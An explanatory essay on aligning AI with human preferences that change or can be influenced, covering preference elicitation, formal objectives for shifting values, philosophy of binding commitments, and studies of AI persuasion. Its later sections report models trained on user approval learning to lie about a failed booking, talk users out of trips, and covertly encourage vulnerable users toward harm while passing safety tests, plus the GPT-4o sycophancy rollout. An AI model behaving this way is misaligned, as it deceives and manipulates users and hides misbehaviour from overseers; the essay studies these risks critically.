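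Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, had people teach a simulated robot carrying a mug of coffee how much weight to give goals such as keeping the mug upright and staying away from a laptop. In one version, the robot discarded its estimates for goals that earlier teaching had covered badly and chose questions to learn them again. In another, it told people which estimates were uncertain and asked them to focus on those. In a study with 12 participants, each change significantly improved how well the robot recovered the intended values, and the two worked better together.

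The researchers had told participants the robot's objectives and shown them good examples, so the study tested whether people could pass on known values with fewer mistakes, not whether they could work out what they valued. Narrow questions also had a drawback. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and in simulations the benefit of focusing on a single feature peaked early and then shrank, because the answers carried no information about trade-offs. Ruth could probably say clearly how much she dreads surgery and how much she hates being depressed, but she may not be able to say which matters more, and her decision depends on that.

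Asking people for their reasons might help, since a choice alone doesn't show which considerations produced it (*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, 2026). In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Nayak, Shaik and colleagues had annotators compare routes taken by a simulated off-road robot and tick reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". A robot trained on both this feedback and the task reward reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% for one trained on the task reward alone. But the feedback included both choices and reasons, so this comparison doesn't show how much the reasons added.

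The reasons people give for their choices may also be wrong. In another part of his study, Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as if it were the chosen one. Participants missed the swap 91% of the time. One, who had picked an answer linking Lucifer to the planet Venus, praised the rejected answer for its "specific and accurate information", although it was full of mistakes. These people were judging unfamiliar text that didn't matter to them, and they saw only one answer while explaining. Ruth would surely notice if somebody recorded her refusal as consent. She might be less reliable in explaining why she refused, especially if the machine suggested a reason.

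### Norms instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that better measurement will never be enough, because part of the problem is the idea that a person's values are a set of scores. It divides decisions into three stages. A person judges the options by separate standards, such as safety or independence, weighs these judgements against each other if she can, and then acts. Sometimes she can't weigh them. The paper's example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option, without finding them equally good.

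Bradley–Terry scores can't represent such a gap, because either two scores are equal or one is higher. One way to detect it is to improve one option slightly. If Ruth found the operation and her present life exactly equal, the offer of a free taxi to the hospital should make her choose the operation. If she is still torn, she didn't find them exactly equal.

The paper proposes that designers align AI systems with norms suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone affected help negotiate those norms. A good doctor must explain the options, get consent and accept a refusal, even when a patient wavers. A machine with the same duties could treat Ruth well without finding out how much she values her moods.

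This avoids the need for a complete set of scores, but some of the difficulty remains. A good assistant still has to work out what Ruth means and which facts she would want to hear. The judgements of the people negotiating the norms will also depend on how someone asks the question. The norms have an advantage here, because people can argue about them in public and at length before any particular patient is involved. But the proposal is philosophical, and the experiments with robots and biased labels don't test it.

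### What more data can settle

Careless errors are a measurement problem. If someone gives her true answer 75% of the time and her errors are independent, the majority of five answers is right about 90% of the time, and the majority of 15 about 98%. Independence matters because 15 answers from one bad afternoon may all share the same mistake.

The effects of wording don't average out in this way. Raters as a group found one version of the nuclear reactor request more harmful than the other, and adding raters would make both averages more precise but wouldn't close the gap between them, so the machine has to ask in several ways. If a patient sees that "90% survive" and "10% die" describe the same operation and then settles on an answer, the earlier conflict was a measurement problem too. If she understands this and still answers differently depending on the wording, asking her more about survival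 rates won't show which answer is really hers. Averaging over many wordings would give a stable number, but that number would depend on which wordings the designers had included.

Someone who really changes their mind may have a definite preference on each occasion, and the machine can learn both. But Ruth has a non-attitude about which make of stimulator is better, meaning she has no preference on any occasion, so asking her 100 times would only measure her habits of guessing. If she could say "I don't know", a single question would get a more accurate answer, and the machine could then choose the more reliable make.

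A preferential gap also leaves no overall preference to find, but for the opposite reason, since Ruth may care a great deal about both her independence and her depression. The machine can learn about each, and more data will improve its account. But it can't discover how she weighs them if she has never done so, and asking her to decide may create the preference.

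## When a person's preferences change, which ones should count?

A machine may learn exactly what someone wants today, then learn just as accurately next month that she wants something else. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order her fast food.

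The assistant can also affect what Alice wants. Suppose its makers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her health worries works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice goes on eating badly and stops feeling guilty about it. She ends up truly satisfied, but the Alice who first asked for help might find this outcome horrifying.

### A reward function that can change

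Reinforcement learning normally uses one fixed reward function, but Carroll and colleagues allow it to change. At each step, their model describes both the world and the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything in her mind that affects how she rates what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, or set of standards. The machine's actions can change the world, the person's standards, or both.

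Each set of standards applies to every possible moment, including moments when the person holds different standards. For example, a sober man can have firm views about whether his friends should let him drive when he is drunk and insists he is fine. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best by all the standards the person could come to hold. Alice's situation is ambiguous because refusing the burger is best by the standards she held last month, but ordering it is best by the ones she holds today.

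An engineer who wrote a single reward function that treated Alice's standards as one more fact about the world would still have to choose between last month's rating of the burger, today's, or some mixture.

### Converting Bob

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can either show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his old self. Each showing scores −100 by his original preferences, even if he is already a conspiracy theorist when it happens, and +100 by the preferences he has as a conspiracy theorist.

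Suppose the machine counts each moment by the standards Bob holds at that moment. The first showing scores −100, because he is still his old self, and each later one scores +100. Over n steps the total is:

−100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100 × (n − 2)

The machine breaks even over two steps, gains 100 over three and gains 800 over ten. So it will convert Bob whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, although ten showings are worth −1,000 by his original standards.

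To conclude from these numbers that Bob is better off as a believer, we have to assume that 100 points mean the same to both versions of him. The original Bob couldn't reliably protect himself by rating the first showing at −10,000, because the believer could then raise his own ratings, and neither would ever have a reason to stop making his ratings more extreme.

Judging each moment by the person's standards at the time can even favour an action that every version of the person opposes. In another of the paper's examples, leaving someone alone scores 5 by his first standards and influencing him scores 0. By his later standards, the scores are 25 and 20. Both versions of him would rather the machine left him alone, and doing so for three steps would earn 15. But if the machine influences him twice and then stops, it earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because he rates both options more highly once he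 has changed. If the numbers measure pleasure, a hedonist might welcome this. Carroll and colleagues think the machine should respect a judgement that all versions of the person share.

They call the underlying problem an incentive for influence. A machine influences someone if her standards develop differently from how they would have if the machine had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every plan that is best by that objective influences her. The definition doesn't imply that influence is bad, since teachers and therapists also change what people want. But it requires a clear idea of what "doing nothing" would be, which is hard to specify for a service such as a news feed that always has to show something.

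Making the machine short-sighted would protect Bob but cause problems in other cases. Clickbait pleases people at first but later leaves them disillusioned with the service. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will keep serving it, while one that plans further ahead has an incentive to stop. How far ahead a system plans therefore affects which kinds of influence it is rewarded for, but no planning length is safe in every case.

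### Derek the poet

The obvious alternative is to count only the preferences a person has at the start, so that the machine seems to gain nothing by changing them. Carroll and colleagues test this on a case adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and rate it at −10 per step.

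A machine that uses only Derek's first standards will make him a poet and keep him one. After 100 steps, he will have lost 1,000 points by his new standards, while the machine's own score keeps rising. The machine will also have changed his preferences, because the life he first wanted changes them.

Fixed preferences can also trap people. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine first meets him, it will keep him one and pull him back if he drifts away. Asking him again every year may not help, because each time he will say he wants to stay as he is. Alice's assistant would keep refusing to order burgers even after she had recovered and thought it over.

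### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could choose.

| Objective | Whose standards count | Why it seems right | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at each moment | She is the one living through that moment | It rewards moving her to standards that are easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Those she holds at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Any influence is fine if she ends up approving, so converting Bob pays even over one step |
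| Initial reward | Those she holds at the start | Changing her seems to gain the machine nothing | It can trap her in old views, or push her into a life she comes to dislike, as with Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have come to hold without the machine | She can still develop in her own way | It gives up on helping her develop better standards, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each moment, but the machine must leave their natural development unchanged | It rules out influence altogether | It often leaves the machine with nothing useful to do |
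| Myopic reward | Those of the present moment, with no planning ahead | The machine can't plan to profit from changing her | It still serves clickbait, and makes the machine less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | It works if they choose well | Someone has to choose, and pursuing those standards can still lead her away from them |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to hold | No version of her does worse than if the machine had done nothing | The versions may disagree so much that the machine can only do nothing |

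The last name is short for "Pareto" and "unambiguous desirability". Under this rule, the machine may follow a plan only if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of standards. The machine also avoids any permitted plan if another is better by some standards and worse by none. This works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher disagree about which career is better, but both think that staying stuck is worst, so the machine may encourage either career. The machine has to leave Bob alone, which seems right.

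Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. After exercising, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Carroll and colleagues gave her case the same mathematical structure as Bob's, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theories. Many people would side with Bob before his preferences changed but with Diana after hers did. A rule that uses only the structure and the scores has to treat the two cases alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. Designers could make the rule consider other facts, such as whether the content is true, but they would then be deciding which facts make a change of mind legitimate.

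ParetoUD would have Alice's assistant refuse to order the burger, because ordering it is worse than inaction by her first standards. But suppose she had a standing order for a burger every Friday. Inaction would then bring the burger, and the assistant would let the order go through because cancelling it would be worse by today's standards. The rule gives opposite results in the two cases because it favors whatever happens by default.

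All eight objectives, then, can reward influence that people wouldn't want or tend to leave the machine doing nothing. The examples are deliberately simple, with made-up scores and only a few possible actions, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail with real people. The model also assumes that the machine knows every set of standards a person could come to hold and what would bring each one about. Real machines would know less, which makes the problem harder. But the model can't directly express preferences about one's own preferences, such as Alice's wish not to want burgers, which might settle some cases. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people usually manage to help one another acceptably without such a theory.

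### Desires that have passed

Parfit asks whether a desire still counts once a person has lost it. Some desires clearly don't, because they are conditional on the person still having them. If you want to swim when the moon rises, you probably want to do so only if you still feel like it then. Other desires aren't conditional in this way. Parfit imagines wanting for fifty years to help save Venice, whether or not he would go on caring about it, and then losing interest. The question is whether he still has a reason to send money.

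Alice's first request was unconditional in the same sense, since she made it for occasions when she would want something else. But unconditional desires may lose their force too. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if his desires later changed. He then lost the desire without thinking any less of poetry. Most people, he says, would find it hard to believe that he still had a strong reason to write poems.

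If past desires don't count because they are past, it is harder to explain why future ones should count as much as present ones. Parfit uses this point to argue against the theory that a rational person gives equal weight to every part of her future. The same problem arises for an assistant that ignores what Alice wanted last month but refuses her the burger because she will regret it tomorrow.

Parfit treats a change in values differently. He borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and risk, and expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If the young man thinks those later values are worthless, he can't sensibly give them the same weight as his present ones. By the same reasoning, a person may ignore an old desire if she now rejects the value behind it. Parfit also sees something arrogant in assuming that one's present values are the best,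 but he points out that doubting them would equally support giving weight to other people's values.

He is writing about what a person has reason to do herself, not what an assistant should do for her, but the distinction helps with both questions. Alice may have decided that she was worrying too much about her health and that an occasional burger is part of a good life. The old instruction then rests on a judgement she has given up, and the assistant should drop it. Or she may think the diet as worthwhile as ever and simply be hungry, in which case the instruction still expresses her values. The assistant would have to find out which is true, and Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed that people can be unreliable about their own reasons.

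### Experiences that change a person

The philosopher L. A. Paul is known for her work on choices that change the person who makes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines a transformative experience as one that teaches someone what it is like, which she couldn't have learned any other way, and changes central things about her, such as her core preferences and goals. Falling in love for the first time is an example. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, identify two difficulties for anyone deciding whether to have such an experience. She has no good evidence beforehand of how valuable it will be to her, and it isn't clear that she should decide only by the preferences she has now.

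The electrodes might be a transformative experience for Ruth, unlike eating a burger for Alice, who presumably knows what burgers are like. After twenty years of depression, Ruth may not know what it would be like to live without it, and the operation could change what she cares about. Paul suggests choosing partly on whether one wants to discover what the new life would be like. A machine could tell Ruth a great deal about other patients, but it would still have to ask her whether she wanted to find out for herself.

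Governments face a similar problem when they "nudge" people, that is, steer their choices without forbidding anything. A common test is whether the nudge makes people better off as judged by themselves. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, finds that the test works best when people already have clear preferences, or when the nudge helps them overcome a self-control problem, but that it can't give a unique answer when the nudge itself produces the preferences people later use to judge it. Alice's first request looks like a self-control case. The test fails for the assistant that soothed her worries, because the assistant created the satisfaction that seems to justify what it did.

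*As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) extends this point to life-changing choices, where people might be happy with the outcome whichever option they took. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) adds that someone may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. According to Carroll and colleagues, he proposes that a nudge should be one that people judge beneficial both before and after it. Bob's conversion fails this condition. Diana's exercise might pass, because Pettigrew asks for a person's overall judgement, and even on the couch Diana might give some weight to how glad she'll be later that she went.

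### Weighing one self against another

Pettigrew has also proposed a general method for making decisions when one's values will change. He was deciding whether to adopt a child, and expected that being a parent would change what he valued. He argues that a person in this position should treat their past, present and future selves as a group, and rate each option by a weighted average of what those selves think of it.

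Suppose Alice rated the burger at −10 last month, rates it at +6 today, and will rate it at −2 next month. If the assistant gives these selves weights of 20%, 50% and 30%, the average is −2 + 3 − 0.6 = 0.4, and it orders the burger. If it shifts 10 percentage points of weight from today's Alice to last month's, the average drops to −1.2 and it refuses. The method makes the disagreement precise, but the answer depends on the weights. Like the sum in Bob's case, the method also assumes that the assistant can compare different selves' ratings on one scale.

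Carroll and colleagues see Pettigrew's approach as real progress but doubt that it gives consistent plans, because someone who resets the weights at every decision may abandon her earlier plans. Letting a machine do the weighing creates another problem. If it gives the original Bob 40% of the weight and the believer 60%, each showing scores 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × 100 = 20, so the machine again has a reason to create the believer. Pettigrew was writing about people who choose for themselves, such as a man who adopts a child knowing that it will change him. That man has at least agreed to the change, but Bob hasn't.

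Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who will prefer being single if she marries, and prefer being married if she stays single. He concludes that how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant to what she ought to do. For Derek, this would mean asking how he would feel about being a poet if he became one, and about not being a poet if he never wrote. That protects him from a life he would dislike, whatever he thinks of it now. But it relies on how people judge the lives they end up with, so the converted Bob's delight with his life would count in favour of his conversion.

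### Requests that bind a later self

None of these approaches gives special weight to Alice's request that the assistant refuse her. Parfit compares such requests to promises. If you promise someone never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs, you may refuse when he does beg, because addiction clouds his judgement. But most people think that someone whose judgement is clear can always release you, whatever the promise said. Similarly, if a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary, but then tells them to retreat, they should retreat.

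By this reasoning, Alice's assistant should refuse her if she is overcome by a craving and obey her if she has thought it over. Ordinary hunger is somewhere between addiction and calm reflection, so the assistant would have to judge how clearly she was thinking.

Parfit also describes a case in which a clear-headed person may be unable to cancel his own request. A young nineteenth-century Russian socialist expects to inherit large estates, and signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he does ask. She may feel that she made the promise to the young man she married, and that the cynic he has become can't release her from it.

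The story doesn't help Alice's assistant much, because it depends on a man losing the ideals that he thought made him who he was, and few people's diets are that important to them. Parfit also admits that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins, and that people could appeal to a new self insincerely.

Courts are similarly divided. *Binding Future Selves* (2014) explains that contract law generally holds people to commitments they regret, but that courts have hesitated to do so in matters of great personal significance, as in *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, a case about a couple's long attempt to have children. This gives some support for holding Alice to her diet more readily than Ruth to an operation she agreed to last year.

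There is a good case for honouring Alice's request. If the assistant always obeys her latest instruction, it can't help her keep a resolution, which is what she wanted it for. Economists have long noted that people get others to hold them to their resolutions, and a machine could do this more reliably than a friend. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the machine would be fully reliable only if the person couldn't switch it off. At present Alice can ignore the assistant and walk to a restaurant. If a superintelligence ran all the restaurants, last month's Alice would have complete control over what today's Alice could eat. Pettigrew notes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) that philosophers have discussed rational choice under changing values at length but have hardly considered autonomy, so there is little work on how to reconcile it with such control.

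When Alice first makes the request, the assistant could avoid much of the difficulty by asking how she would want to cancel it. She might choose a one-day delay, which would probably outlast a craving but not a real change of mind. The assistant would then be following her own rule about which of her preferences counts, though she could regret the rule too.

Ruth could make a similar arrangement. If she fears she might agree to the electrodes in an unusually bad week, she could tell the machine now to accept a yes only if she repeats it a month later. If she had really changed her mind, the rule would prolong her depression by a month, but the surgeons could still operate afterwards.

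## What if the machine changes what people want?

Ruth's one-month rule protects her from a bad week, but not from a machine that spends the month changing her mind. If a machine is rewarded for people's approval, it can do what they want, or it can get them to want what it was going to do anyway. A machine that changes what Ruth wants never has to disobey her. It can wait for her approval after getting her to agree, so its deference doesn't protect her. The examples of Alice and Bob showed how an objective can reward this kind of influence, and Yudkowsky's rewired programmers were an extreme case of it.

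### Following values wherever they go

The problem remains with value learning, in which the machine aims at what people value rather than at their approval. Suppose its final goal is to satisfy human values, whatever they turn out to be. Those values depend partly on genes and partly on upbringing, schooling, news and conversation, and a superintelligence would affect most of these even if it didn't mean to. It could also steer people's values deliberately and still be pursuing a goal that doesn't rule this out.

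A capable agent normally has a reason to protect its goal. A father who loves his children would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to them, because by his present standards the result would be terrible. But a machine whose goal is to satisfy whatever people value can change their values without changing its goal. As with Bob, it may even gain by doing so, for instance by persuading Ruth to want the surgery or to stop minding the depression.

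The designers could instead use people's initial values, or the values people would have had without the machine, but both are harder to use with a superintelligence. People today have hardly thought about many of the choices it would create. For the second option, it would also have to work out how society would have developed without a machine that runs much of it. A ban on lies, terror and addiction would rule out the crudest ways of changing what people want, but the machine could still use most of the methods that schools, churches and advertisers use.

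The problem gets worse if people can also alter their own nature, with drugs, brain implants or changes to their children's genes. They might approve of each small change, so the machine would help without overruling anyone. Suppose each round of changes preserves 95% of what people cared about before it. After 50 rounds, only about 8% of the original values would be left.

One reply is that many changes in values are corrections of factual beliefs. Someone who thinks fish feel no pain may start to care about them when he learns that they do, but he cared about pain all along. On this view, a good machine would help people correct their mistakes and keep their final goals fixed. This is hard to do when people can't say which of their wishes are final, and a machine that locked in the wrong ones would do lasting damage. Nobody knows how far values would drift. The original argument shows only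 that a machine told to follow them would have no reason to stop the drift.

### Training on thumbs up

An early experiment showed how training for approval can teach a model to influence people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small language model that already behaved safely. Other models played the users and rated its answers thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers repeatedly trained the small model on this feedback.

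In one scenario, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking system failed and the user couldn't see that it had. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. When the researchers filtered harmful answers out of the training data, the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather. Users who no longer wanted to travel had no reason to complain about the missing ticket.

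In another scenario, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to take drugs or steal. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a few gave them to encouragement. Even when these few made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were the same as before training. Mixing in ordinary safety training didn't help much, even when it made up three quarters of the data. When the model had to write out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

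No real people took part, and the researchers gave the vulnerable users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent, although the targeting also appeared without such an obvious clue. The model was also trained to please users over only one or two turns of conversation. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm didn't grow noticeably. So the experiment is good evidence that training for approval can teach a model to exploit weaknesses people already have, but not that it can teach a model to reshape somebody over years.

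A milder case affected real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

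Quick ratings had favoured the flattery, but OpenAI noticed the problem within two days by watching early use, including feedback from users. The case therefore doesn't count only against deferring to people. The company could also still restore the old model, which might not be possible with a superintelligence.

### What flattery does to people

OpenAI's account explains why the model flattered people, but not how flattery affects them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common flattery is. On average, 11 leading models approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged against the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of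 them.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Afterwards, those who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted their chatbot more and were keener to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, and that it mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often.

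Everyone in that experiment talked to a chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. The researchers also asked about intentions straight after the chat and didn't check who later apologised. Still, the result is a problem for any machine that learns from approval, because people preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to put things right.

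Later studies followed people for longer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found the effect described in its title in an experiment that assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks. Other changes seem to happen without flattery. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people in every group came to feel closer to the chatbot over repeated sessions, find it more competent and tell it more about themselves. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human next time. But they made that choice immediately afterwards, so the change may not have lasted.

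### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The best test of whether a chatbot can quietly change people's views in ordinary use found very little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

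Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely views are spread). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the policy, the hidden arguments would have shifted the vote by about one percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

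One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secret version had seen any mention of a basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% still never saw one. If the secret instructions affected only the 60% who saw a mention, the effect on them was about 0.034 / 0.6 = 0.057, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks apparently have much less effect than a whole conversation.

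This is reassuring about today's chatbots, but less so about a superintelligence. The chatbot had to wait for an opening and could make its case at most once in a conversation. A machine that chose Ruth's news, ran her clinic and talked to her every day could create its own openings, again and again. Also, the study measured opinions about one policy, and those may be easier or harder to change than a person's values.

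Two smaller studies looked more directly at values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults advised strangers on real dilemmas. Some first spent up to ten minutes discussing the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The rest read a fixed list of considerations written by the same models. Those who talked to a chatbot then gave more weight to personal interests, especially success and power, and less to their ties and duties to others. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, but it had almost vanished by the next task. So a machine can change people's priorities without anyone intending it, at least for a few minutes.

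A change in what people want may last longer when somebody intends it. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which a chatbot tried to shift people's moral judgements in five-minute chats, and the shift persisted for two weeks. But *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had only 47 participants at the follow-up, and its result covers moral judgements, not behaviour. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that controlled studies of repeated AI use typically last only weeks, and nobody has measured the effects of ten years with a persuasive machine.

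### Teaching or manipulation?

A machine that never changed anybody's mind would be a poor adviser. If Ruth thinks that patients with electrodes can't speak normally, when most can, it should tell her. The designers need a way to distinguish such advice from manipulation. They could require that the person is informed, that she would have endorsed the change beforehand, or that she endorses it afterwards.

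Requiring that people be informed rules out the secret version of the chatbot, because its users didn't know it was influencing them. But telling people who is talking gives them little protection. In one of Cheng's experiments, flattering advice swayed people as much when they were told it came from an AI as when they were told it came from a person. True statements can also mislead. Suppose 40 patients like Ruth have had the operation and half of them regret it. A machine could describe only the 20 happy ones without saying anything false. To inform her properly, it would have to tell her about the others too. Realistic cases involve thousands of facts, and somebody has to choose which ones to mention.

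A machine could also give Ruth a fair selection of facts and still be too good at arguing. The open conversations about a basic income moved its supporters 0.42 standard deviations against it and its opponents 0.22 in favour. Perhaps both groups learned something they hadn't considered. But if a machine could have talked Ruth into either answer with true statements, her yes is better evidence of which answer it argued for than of which one is better for her.

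Asking people to endorse a change beforehand works well when they want help to change, as Alice did with her diet, but it is too strict for ordinary learning. A man who dislikes immigrants might refuse to let anyone make him like them. If he then works beside immigrants for a year and changes his mind, nobody has manipulated him. It is better to ask him about the method than about the result. He might well accept that getting to know people is a fair way to change his opinion of them, whereas Bob would presumably reject a news feed that showed him whatever would make him approve of it. But this test needs an earlier judgement that the machine hasn't influenced, and someone who had grown up with the machine wouldn't have one. Small children can't give one either, though their parents are right to teach them to share.

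Endorsement afterwards is the easiest to check, but successful manipulation also produces it, as Bob's conversion showed. Regret is better evidence because people feel it in spite of the machine's influence. For example, Ruth might agree to the operation, then feel cheated when she learns exactly how the machine persuaded her.

A sensible rule would therefore require the machine to be open about what it is doing, use only methods the person has accepted in advance, and treat later regret as a reason to stop. This would let Diana's trainer nudge her off the couch if she had agreed to nudges, and it would protect Bob. It would also block some beneficial changes that people would never agree to, such as treatment for an addict who wants only the drug.

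### A limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose writing rules like these into the machine's objective. They think a machine that talks to people will inevitably shape their preferences, so designers should govern how those preferences form instead of treating them as a fixed target. The machine would try to improve people's lives, but only within five constraints. It should avoid setting a person's immediate wants against her deeper values, and she should endorse the outcome at the end. It should limit how much it changes her, avoid adding to her factual errors, and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

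The limit on change is the most distinctive part. The machine compares the preferences a person is likely to have under its plan with those she would have under some baseline, such as being left alone, and adds up the gaps over time. Suppose Ruth's wish for the operation would stay at 2 out of 10 without the machine, but would rise to 3, 4 and 5 over three weeks under its plan. The gaps are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. If the limit on the total is 5, the machine must drop the plan or persuade her less. A second limit caps the gap at any one time. Kanwal and Tran describe this cap as a limit on speed, but as written it only limits distance from the baseline, so a cap of 2 would let the machine move Ruth from 2 to 4 overnight.

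Of the three tests, the constraints cover endorsement afterwards and part of being informed, but not whether the person would have agreed beforehand. The influence budget has to make up for that. Without the budget, the machine could satisfy the endorsement rule by converting Bob, and could end the conflict between Ruth's wish to feel like herself and her wish to feel better by removing one of those wishes.

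The budget depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a teaching machine could use a human tutor as its baseline, which would allow far more influence than a baseline of leaving the pupil alone. They admit that leaving people alone is the wrong baseline where their preferences come from addiction or discrimination. So somebody still has to decide which changes are improvements before the machine can measure whether it has changed people too much. The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and it leaves open how to measure a preference well enough to enforce a budget.

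### A thousand simulated people

Strict limits on influence can also do harm if the machine keeps relying on what people used to want. To study this, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant, in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Each person's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space. At every step, the point moves a little at random, a little towards the values of friends, and a little towards the values that suit current circumstances, which keep changing. The assistant pulls the point back towards a running average of the person's past values.

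For a single person in steadily changing circumstances, the distance between her values and those that suit her circumstances settles at:

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Here v is how fast circumstances change, w is how fast she learns from them, α is how strongly the assistant pulls her back, and λ is how fast it updates its picture of her. With the simulation's standard settings for v and w, the lag is 0.04 without an assistant. An assistant with α and λ both at 0.1 doubles the lag to 0.08, and one that pulls five times as hard raises it to 0.24. If that assistant also updates five times as fast, the lag falls back to 0.08. So an influential assistant does less harm if it updates its picture of a person quickly.

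A sudden upheaval makes the problem worse. In one run, people with weak assistants soon recovered, while those with strong ones stayed badly adapted and kept using them because the assistants still agreed with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". In their model, sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape because people can't tell that the assistant's picture of them is out of date.

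The damage can spread from individuals to society. If institutions follow the average person's values, assistants that hold people back also slow the institutions down. Society can also become less diverse. When the researchers gave two groups different circumstances and made social pressure very strong, both ended up with the same average values, which suited neither. In the basic model, this convergence comes from people copying one another, and the personal assistants don't affect the final result. In an extension, values set by the developer pulled everyone's values together even without strong social pressure.

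Many of the simulation's findings follow from its assumptions. The assistants can only pull people towards their own past, so it can't show what would happen if assistants steered them somewhere new. It also treats whatever suits present circumstances as the right thing to value. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that if society were turning against human rights, a strong attachment to old values might protect people. They propose an assistant that weakens its pull when a person's values lag behind her circumstances. To do this, it would need to know whether she should adapt to those circumstances or resist them.

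## What does deferring to people cost, and when is it worth it?

Suppose a machine leaves Ruth's wishes alone and asks her whether she wants the operation, and she refuses. She misses out on happiness if the electrodes would have made her happier, but asking has protected her if the operation would have gone badly. Whether the machine should ask therefore depends on how often each of them is wrong.

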